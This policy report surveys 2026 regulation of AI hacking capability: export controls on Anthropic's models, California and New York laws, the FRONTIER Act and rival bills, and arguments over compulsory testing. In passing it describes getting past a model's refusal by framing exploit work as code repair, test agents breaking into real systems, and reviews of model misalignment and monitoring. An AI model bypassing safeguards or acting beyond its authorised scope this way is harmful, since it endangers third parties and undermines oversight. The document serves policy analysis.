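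Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would rate a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. It might score high on the last, since "fix this code" is an obvious prompt. The companies would still have to agree how to combine the scores, and the government would have to decide what score justifies taking a model off the market.

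### The dispute over who chose the users

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called the restriction a short-term step while it and the government worked out a repeatable process. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". On 3 July Axios reported that the model's full release was still on hold.

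Two weeks later, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use new models through Glasswing and Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report and links the change to a government programme called Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

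The White House's answer leaves the question open, because a company can join a scheme voluntarily and still lose control over who uses its model. Records that the government later withheld from Protect Democracy support CNBC's account, since officials were already approving partners on 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch.

The government placed legal restrictions on Anthropic but only made a request to OpenAI. From 26 to 30 June, Anthropic could not give Mythos 5 to an organisation outside the annex without a licence, and Lutnick had reserved the right to change the list at any time. OpenAI, however, had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline, and the government has since made clear that it could do so again. In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan,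 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

### The earlier controls on intrusion software

Governments had tried to control hacking tools through export law before. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, 41 countries in 2015, agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technology, and each member controls exports of the listed items under its own law. In 2013 they added items related to "intrusion software", roughly software that evades a computer's defences to take data or run an intruder's instructions. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) explains that the main targets were surveillance tools sold to governments.

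The entry covered the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technology needed to develop such software, but not the software itself. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed applying these controls to penetration-testing products and unpublished research on how to exploit flaws. License applications involving zero-day exploits would face a presumption of refusal.

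Suppose an American researcher found a flaw in a German company's software. To show it was serious, she might need to send the company details of how to exploit it. Under the proposal, she could have needed a licence to do so, and the company's customers would have stayed exposed while she waited.

The bureau received almost 300 comments. Many objected that the rule covered far more than intended, burdened legitimate work with licences and could cripple security research, according to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021). The United States then sought to renegotiate the entry itself. That effort failed in 2016, according to Steptoe's *Cybersecurity community beware*, but succeeded in 2017. A narrower US rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry.

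| | US proposal, 2015 | US rule, 2021 | Order to Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it controlled | Tools for creating or operating intrusion software, and technology for developing it | The same categories, with narrower wording | Mythos and Fable models, by name |
| Where a licence was needed | Every country except Canada | Mainly for government users in listed countries and some private users | Every country, and foreign nationals in the US |
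| Protection for defenders | Very little | Exemptions for reporting flaws, responding to attacks and most other legitimate exports | None at first, then a list of approved organisations |
| Public comment | Two months, before any rule took effect | About six weeks, before the rule took effect | None |

### Definitions and exemptions for AI models

The 2013 entry failed because it described attackers' tools by their technical function, and defenders' tools have the same functions. The 2021 rule also considers the user and the purpose. An exporter can send a penetration-testing tool to most countries without a licence, unless it knows or has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission.

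Purpose is harder to judge when the tool is an AI model that anyone can use. The German company in the example is easy to identify and has an obvious reason to want the details, whereas a model gets requests from strangers who may lie about their reasons. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's refusal by presenting their task as a repair, so an exemption for every request to repair code would also allow the technique that led to the order. An exemption would have to depend on something the provider can check, such as the user's identity or proof that the user maintains the code. The June annex relied on identity, but a software maintainer who was not on the list had no published way to join it.

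The order named the models it controlled, which made its scope clear but gave other developers no guidance about their own models. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish technical parameters that apply to every developer. A threshold based on hacking ability would treat competitors alike, but it would work only if the department also set rules for testing.

The 2021 rule also leaves published software outside export controls. If the department treated open-weight models the same way, it could restrict Fable 5 but not an equally capable model that anyone can download. Defenders who lost access to Fable 5 might turn to a Chinese model, a risk that five senators raised in an August letter to the administration (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

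In 2015 the bureau could legally have issued its rule without consulting anyone, but it asked for comments, admitted that it did not know what the effects would be, and learned of the problems before the rule could do any damage. By the time more than 100 security leaders and experts asked the government to lift the controls in June 2026, the models were already offline (SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*).

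A government that has found a real danger cannot wait two months for comments. A statute could let an emergency order take effect immediately but expire within weeks unless officials showed the developer their evidence and considered its reply. In their letter, the senators asked the administration to explain what notice a company now gets and what opportunity it has to present technical evidence and to appeal.

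## US state laws and the federal bills of 2026

Congress has not passed a law on testing advanced AI models, so the main binding US rules for developers come from the states. California requires the largest developers to assess their models for catastrophic risks, including some cyberattacks, and to publish the results. New York will do the same from January 2027. Developers carry out these assessments themselves, but several proposals in Congress would add outside assessors, and most of them would let the government stop a dangerous model.

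### What California and New York require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025)).

California's law applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The 400-billion-parameter model in the EU example would need nearly three times as much computation to be covered. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, operations used in later fine-tuning also count. Most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

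SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

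An agent that shut down a power grid by itself would fit this definition. A model that helped a skilled hacker at every step probably would not, because a human would be in charge and the clause on expert help doesn't cover cyber weapons. A series of smaller attacks might not count either. If criminals used an agent to do $20 million of damage to each of 100 hospitals, the total would be $2 billion, but California would have to show that the whole campaign was one incident.

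Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage these risks, and must follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish their risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part in them (Mayer Brown (2025)). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds the words "if any" to the last item, so a developer can comply by reporting that no outsider tested the model. A developer that already publishes this information in a system card meets this disclosure requirement. The law does not prescribe a hacking test, a token budget or a pass mark.

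California's *SB 53* also covers models that a company uses only internally, an area where the EU's rules are weak. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use. These summaries are confidential, and the law exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public records law.

California's Attorney General enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state is still deciding how to implement it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, predicts that those choices will influence policy elsewhere.

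New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was originally quite different from California's SB 53, but amendments in 2026 brought its thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk into line with the California law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. By June 2026 a third state also had a law on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

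### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, first proposed federal rules in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have required licensed "independent verification organisations" to audit large developers twice a year (IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*). It also included a voluntary federal testing programme and a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The ban was contentious, and Republican Chip Roy called federal pre-emption of state law a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

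Obernolte and Trahan revised the proposal and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. In a statement on Capitol Releases, a policy director at the auditing group AVERI praised the bill's narrower pre-emption and strong auditing provisions. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) divides developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

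| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an annual auditor, and report on risks from internal use every three months |
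| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Undergo continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

The Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and review the thresholds every two years, but could only raise the thresholds. If better training methods made a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

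The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's, but it also covers help with developing or releasing a "cyber weapon" if that help is not publicly available. A model could therefore meet the definition even with a human hacker in charge. The bill does not define "cyber weapon", so the term might include a working exploit for a hospital scanner, or only a finished tool that can cause damage on its own.

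This uncertainty would matter in a dispute like the one over Claude Fable 5, in which Anthropic argued that other models could find the same flaws. The bill excludes already public information only if it is available from a source other than an AI model, so a developer could not claim that exclusion by pointing to a competitor's model. The developer could still argue that help from a model on general sale is "publicly available", and a court would have to reconcile the two clauses.

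The bill is also stricter about accidents than California's law. In California, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in at Hugging Face caused neither. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that its agents were responsible. It would not have had to tell Hugging Face.

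### How verification organisations would work

The annual auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework, even if that framework is weak, while the verification organisation judges whether the framework and the developer's safeguards are good enough.

To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan to the Under Secretary describing its benchmarks, methods, staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary would have to find that every part of the plan is adequate and that the organisation is independent of the AI industry. Unlike the auditors that six companies promised to hire under the September accord, these organisations could lose their licences for poor work, such as approving a model that turned out to lack adequate safeguards. An organisation would keep its licence if it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

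Each developer would hire its own verification organisation and presumably pay it. The bill forbids developers from making an annual auditor's pay depend on the result, but has no such rule for verification organisations and leaves conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations. Those regulations would be hard to write. Few companies meet the $10 billion spending threshold, so an organisation might have only two or three clients, and losing one could put it out of business. A strict reading of "independent of the AI industry" would exclude experienced laboratories such as Irregular. Verification organisations could not subcontract the work to such a laboratory either, because subcontractors must meet the same conflict-of-interest rules.

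A bigger gap for hacking ability is that the bill does not say whether a verification organisation must run its own tests on the model. The organisation must have access to the developer's "systems" and to all information it reasonably needs, and it must disclose any limits on that access. It could use this access to run the model on a cyber range with its safeguards off, or to read the developer's own results and judge whether they look sound. The Under Secretary could require the first approach, because the bill calls for regulations that set minimum requirements for assessments.

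The organisation would then decide whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Suppose a model brings $2 billion in benefits a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing a cyberattack that does $50 billion of damage:

expected damage = 0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million

On a simple reading of the standard, the model passes. If the chance is 5%, the expected damage is $2.5 billion and the model fails. Hacking tests do not measure that probability, so an assessor could not tell from the results alone which figure was right. A developer could also pass by finding more benefits instead of reducing the risk. A fixed limit, such as a maximum success rate on a specified cyber range, would measure the danger less completely, but two assessors would be more likely to reach the same answer.

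A verification organisation must report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommendations, and the organisation then has seven days to say whether the response is adequate. The developer publishes a redacted version of the report.

These assessments are not tied to releases, so a company could launch a model the day after one report and sell it for months before the next. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after a major change to a model. A developer that rejected the recommendations would not necessarily break the law. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for developers that fail to hire an organisation, give it access or answer its reports. It contains no penalty specifically for leaving a weakness uncorrected, although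 the Under Secretary's regulations must cover when corrective action is mandatory.

The bill's liability rules could give an assessor more protection when a failed test does more damage. Licensed organisations are protected from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except where their deliberate misconduct causes death or serious injury. If a model escaped during an assessment and damaged one company's database, the company could probably still sue the assessor, because the loss would be too small to count as catastrophic, but if the same escape caused $2 billion of damage to banks, the assessor could be immune. The protection is meant to encourage honest judgements about models and should not cover carelessness in running the tests.

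The scheme would also start slowly. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 30 June. If the first organisation got its licence that day, the largest developers would have until 30 June 2028 to hire a licensed organisation, and the first report might not arrive until the end of 2028. At the growth rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the time horizon of the best models would increase about 34-fold in the two years between the bill becoming law and that report. The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke an organisation's licence if its methods become obsolete, which could happen before it had finished its first assessment.

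### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

As soon as the bill became law, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike most of the scheme, this power would cover every frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

The bill defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so a model that already creates a foreseeable and material risk of a billion-dollar attack might qualify even if no attack was close. The Secretary could act on a preliminary judgement, without any technical test. Normally the Secretary would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger was too urgent.

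If this law had applied when the government acted against Anthropic on 12 June 2026, the company could have asked for a hearing by 22 June. The Secretary would have had to show it the information behind the order and decide within 30 days. Without a final order, the restriction would have ended by 27 July at the latest. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it based on new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could bring up to ten years in prison.

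These rules would have given Anthropic the evidence and the hearing it lacked, but might not have shortened its ban. The government withdrew the actual controls after 18 days, while the bill allows a provisional order to last 45 days. Until the order became final, a developer could challenge it in court only on constitutional grounds. A small company whose only product was offline might go out of business in that time.

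The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose, but they might still use them for another stated reason, such as keeping sensitive technology away from a foreign government. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic already relied partly on military intelligence concerns.

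### Rival proposals and where they stand

On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require a means of shutting down the most powerful AI models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in emergencies such as a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports proposed fines of up to $2 million a day for a company without the required switch and $20 million a day for ignoring an order. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. The agency could therefore set a threshold based on hacking ability, but the bill mainly concerns whether a company can stop its model, which a capability evaluation does not measure.

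In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would make developers design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on 14 September that no text had appeared and that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to test their models. Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats. If the final text listed only those threats, it might not cover a model that was excellent at hacking.

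Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own AI safety framework in October that includes a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)).

Anthropic has also sent lawmakers a draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today.

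The most recent proposal is the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. They published an outline on 19 November and were still seeking expert comments on the text. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and create an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy says it would also bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check developers' work.

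The SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act differ most clearly over state law. Jacobs describes her bill, the SAFE AI Act, as a minimum that states could build on. The FRONTIER Act would indefinitely bar states from imposing new obligations on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside assessment or incident reporting. From the day it became law, it would probably prevent California from enforcing the core of SB 53. Developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, so they might spend much of that year with no legal duty to have one. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

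| Proposal | Who would check or test | Who could stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Licensed verification organisations | Not given | Discussion draft, since revised |
| FRONTIER Act | Auditors and licensed verification organisations | Secretary of Commerce | Introduced in July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not given | Department of Homeland Security | Introduced in July |
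| Senate draft | In dispute | The federal government | Under negotiation in September |
| SAFE AI Act | Outside assessors | The federal government | Outline published in November |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

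### A small firm's vulnerability-finding agent

Suppose a firm with 12 employees and $3 million in annual revenue sells an agent that searches companies' software for flaws and writes exploits to prove the flaws are real. The firm rents its model from a large developer and builds the scaffold itself. If a customer used the agent against someone else's network, it could do serious damage.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would require the firm to test the agent, because the firm has not trained a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act would not either. The developer of the underlying model would have to assess that model, but could miss what the firm's scaffold adds. In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could order the developer to stop supplying the firm, since an order may restrict a model's release to particular customers or for particular purposes. The Secretary would first have to find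 a catastrophic risk, and nobody would have been required to check the agent for one.

The firm might instead download a large open-weight model and train it further on records of successful attacks. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count the original training together with later fine-tuning, so the firm's version could be a frontier model. It is less clear whether the firm would be a frontier developer, but it would not be under the more natural reading, which requires a developer to have used more than 10²⁶ operations itself. If a court disagreed, the FRONTIER Act would require the firm to publish a report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. The firm would still not have to assess the model's hacking ability, because the duty to have a safety framework starts at $1 billion in AI spending.

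If the firm trained its own small hacking model, like the 30-billion-parameter one in the EU example, it would use less than 2% of the computation needed to reach either threshold. As in the EU, a model that could only hack would not be covered, however much computation its training used.

| Regime | Agent on a rented model | Agent on a fine-tuned open-weight frontier model | Agent on a small model of its own |
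|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Covered only through orders to the model's developer | Unclear | Not covered |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Depends on the agency's rules | Depends on the agency's rules | Depends on the agency's rules |
| Senate draft | Probably not covered | Unclear | Probably not covered |
| SAFE AI Act | Probably not covered | Unclear | Probably not covered |

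States could fill this gap even if the FRONTIER Act passed. The bill preserves their power to regulate companies that deploy AI systems without building the model, so California could require anyone selling an agent that writes exploits to test it first. California could probably apply the same rule to the firm's own small model, since the bill defines catastrophic risk only in relation to frontier models. So far, the only mandatory check the firm can expect is the assessment under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which doesn't measure hacking ability and applies only if the firm sells the agent in Europe.

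## Should testing be compulsory, and who should do it?

The firm with 12 employees is in a common position. In the eight cases so far, the tests that measure hacking ability most directly are voluntary, while the legally required checks mostly measure something else. The table compares the cases on the five elements of a testing requirement. The state laws and the main federal bill have separate rows because Congress has not passed the bill.

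| Case | Trigger | What testers measure | Assessor | Consequence | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's contest | A team enters | Flaws found and repaired | DARPA and its contractor | Prize money | None |
| AISI | AISI picks a model and, if it is closed, the developer agrees | How much of an attack a model can carry out | AISI | Published findings | None |
| Tests of 2026 that reached real systems | Developers and AISI decide to test | Hacking ability with safeguards off | Developers, Irregular and AISI | Disclosure and new testing practices | Unclear, though the Commission is questioning two developers |
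| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or designation | Systemic risks, with hacking named in a voluntary code | The developer, usually with outside evaluators, or the AI Office | The developer decides on release, but the Commission can order a withdrawal | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Sale of software or a connected device | The product's own security | The manufacturer or a notified body | No sale without an assessment | Fines and withdrawal from December 2027 |
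| US order of June 2026 | The developer asks for a review | A classified benchmark of hacking ability | The NSA | Early access for the government and trusted partners | None |
| Export controls on Anthropic | Warnings about a bypass of the safeguards | Nothing published | The NSA and CAISI | A licence requirement that took two models offline | Criminal and civil penalties, on a doubtful legal basis |
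| California and New York laws | More than 10²⁶ operations, plus high revenue for most duties | Catastrophic risks, including some cyberattacks | The developer | A published report | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for richer developers | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Auditors and licensed verification organisations | Recommendations, or an emergency suspension | Fines and prison, if Congress passes it |

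The EU AI Act comes closest to fully requiring testing, but each developer sets its own risk tiers and decides whether to release its system.

### Arguments for compulsion

Developers can withdraw access that they grant voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators such as METR access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. A bank cannot remove its supervisor, but *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes.

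Companies also change their promises. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a complaint by the safety advocate Nathan Calvin about the third version of Anthropic's safety policy, which dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He may be right, but outsiders cannot rely on a promise that the company can change when competition gets harder.

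A law that makes testing compulsory can set a minimum level of access for testers and leave companies free to offer more. This addresses the best objection to such a law, which is that it could leave testers with less access than they have now because a company facing penalties might hand over only what the law names. The minimum need not be low, since the European Commission's July regulation covers a model's parameters and source code.

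Developers also judge their own products, and they miss things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for break-ins during its tests missed one, which was in a batch of unsearched transcripts. Staff discovered the batch while collecting records to share with METR for an outside review. In May, METR (2026) found that a different Anthropic report had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". That report argued that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

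Developers can argue that they know their systems best and that they published many of these failures themselves. Any scheme will have to start from their tests. But they choose what to publish and when, and Google confirmed its break-ins only after a newspaper had learned of them.

The most important argument for compulsory testing is that a model can harm people outside the company that develops it. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's tests, and a hospital has no contract with the developer of the model that an intruder uses. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore test too little. Liability, the obvious alternative, suits hacking badly. Companies could release what they liked and pay for the damage, and nobody would have to design a test, but the victim would first have to find out which model the intruder used, and the developer would then argue that a criminal caused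 the harm. The damage could also exceed what a small seller could pay.

At least one large developer now wants testing to be compulsory. On 9 September OpenAI urged Congress to pass national rules before it adjourned. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that the company's requests include common protocols for testing and independent assessment, incident reports, and prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. OpenAI also wants a compulsory test before deployment, but that test would measure alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model can behave as intended and still be very good at hacking, so GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking ability OpenAI rated "Critical", could pass with that ability intact. The common testing protocols could still cover hacking, depending on how Congress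 wrote them.

A company's support is weak evidence that a rule is strict. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reports that OpenAI's president helps fund a political group that wants federal law to override state AI laws. A national test that replaced stricter state rules could leave OpenAI with fewer duties than it has now. But OpenAI also backed four California bills, some of them on independent evaluation and auditor standards, and the governor had signed two of them the day before. Federal testing also has support outside the industry. Senator Maria Cantwell, for instance, included it in her October framework.

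### Arguments against compulsion

Defenders cannot use a model while it is being tested. Forbes' *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (2026) quotes Daniel Castro, who leads a technology think tank, warning that innovation could "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wanted reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks".

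A 30-day testing delay would use up roughly a seventh to a quarter of the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail closed ones on AISI's tests. A government could recover most of that time by letting vetted defenders use the model during the test, instead of afterwards as the June order provides.

The risk of breaking their own systems, rather than limited access to AI, may be what holds defenders back. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that David Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon thinks ideas about autonomous defence are not yet mature enough to rely on. A hospital cannot tolerate a crashed server as easily as an attacker can. A credible test of whether an agent's patches break things might therefore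 bring defensive tools into use sooner.

Compulsory testing would take a larger share of revenue from small firms than from large ones. Most of the expense would be expert time rather than computing. Sixty attempts at AISI's main range cost about $5,100 in computing, but if two outside experts each charged $2,000 a day for 20 working days, their fees would be $80,000. That is almost 3% of revenue for a firm with $3 million in annual revenue, and trivial for the largest developers. Repeating the test for every monthly update would cost the smaller firm $960,000 a year, nearly a third of its revenue.

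Open-source researchers may have no revenue to pay for testing. But exempting all open-source tools would be a mistake, because the attackers who found the MONAI Label flaw ran their agents on an open-source tool. A law could exempt research that nobody outside the project can use, and have a public institute test the most capable free tools at its own expense.

Tests also become outdated quickly. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. On 1 December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two models had solved Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range AISI has built, which has no planted flaw. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* advises all organisations to reconsider their risk.

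A statute that named either test could be out of date before a court had interpreted it. Legislators can avoid this by specifying the dangerous capability in the law, such as the ability to take over a defended company network, and letting an institute replace the test for it. Old tests still have some value, because a model that completes an old cyber range has shown that it can take over such a network, which may be enough to justify restrictions.

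### Open-weight models and resold access

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. The agency attributed the rise to attackers combining hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). An API lets software use a model that runs on the developer's servers, and an illegal reseller sells this access without the right to do so.

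The frameworks are scaffolds originally designed to test a company's own defences. The NCSC named six, including Cairn, which the MONAI Label attackers used. The most prominent was Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

The attacks needed little skill. In one case Johnson describes, an intruder gave an agent the name of a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked it to find a way in, without explaining how to explore the network or what to attack. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send its own commands to a database. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, says many groups use older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome.

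Requiring new closed models to pass a capability test before release would have stopped few of these attacks. Attackers already have the open models on their own computers. Resellers do trade in closed models, but to stop them the provider would have to check its customers' identities and notice when one account serves many strangers, which a capability test does not do. The NCSC also found that the attackers used no new weaknesses and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. If a government wants fewer break-ins this winter, funding patching would help more than funding tests.

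Supporters of mandatory testing before release can reply that it is meant for attacks that are not yet common. Open-weight models still trail the strongest closed ones at writing exploits, as Kimi K3's results showed in July. Defenders can therefore use tests of closed models to learn what attackers may be able to download some months later. Testing before release matters even more for open-weight models, because nobody can recall these models afterwards.

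Compulsory testing before release works only if the developer is within the law's reach. A laboratory abroad can publish its model anyway, and a fine would not delete the copies. The requirement would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by months at most, and the delay helps little unless defenders use it to repair software.

### China's compulsory filing system

China already requires security assessments for some AI services. According to Forbes, rules from 2023 apply to public generative AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Providers must carry out the assessment and file with registries that the Cyberspace Administration of China manages.

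The rules do not require a test of hacking ability. They cover any chatbot that can influence the public, even one with no hacking skill, but might not cover a hacking agent that a firm sells only to other companies. The public results on how well Kimi K3 hacks came from British and American government testers, not from the filing system.

The power to hold back products does not guarantee a useful test. Forbes ties the Chinese system to information control and warns that an American safety review could turn into a licensing regime. It recommends that Congress define a narrow class of models, name the risks and set time limits, and it lists the lack of a right to appeal among the dangers. The order against Anthropic in June lacked most of these protections.

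### What METR could establish about Anthropic

A law that calls for outside review must also specify how much the reviewer may see. METR reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times in 2026 under different terms. The reviews concerned risks other than hacking, but they show what an outsider can learn from a developer.

In August Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. In October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods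 would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to suspect that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge whether its conclusion followed from the evidence but not whether the evidence was complete. They could also warn that the conclusion depended on abilities that are growing quickly. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. It did neither, but if it had blocked the review, the public might never have heard of it.

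The terms have since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members have company hardware and desks, and that Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis.

With greater access, METR learned more than it could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions without restriction, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and describe what was missing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought the models might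 already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A law with thresholds would need this kind of second opinion on whether models had crossed them.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries about relying on such opinions. She argues that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and that safety standards cannot develop if the public has to trust judgements it cannot examine.

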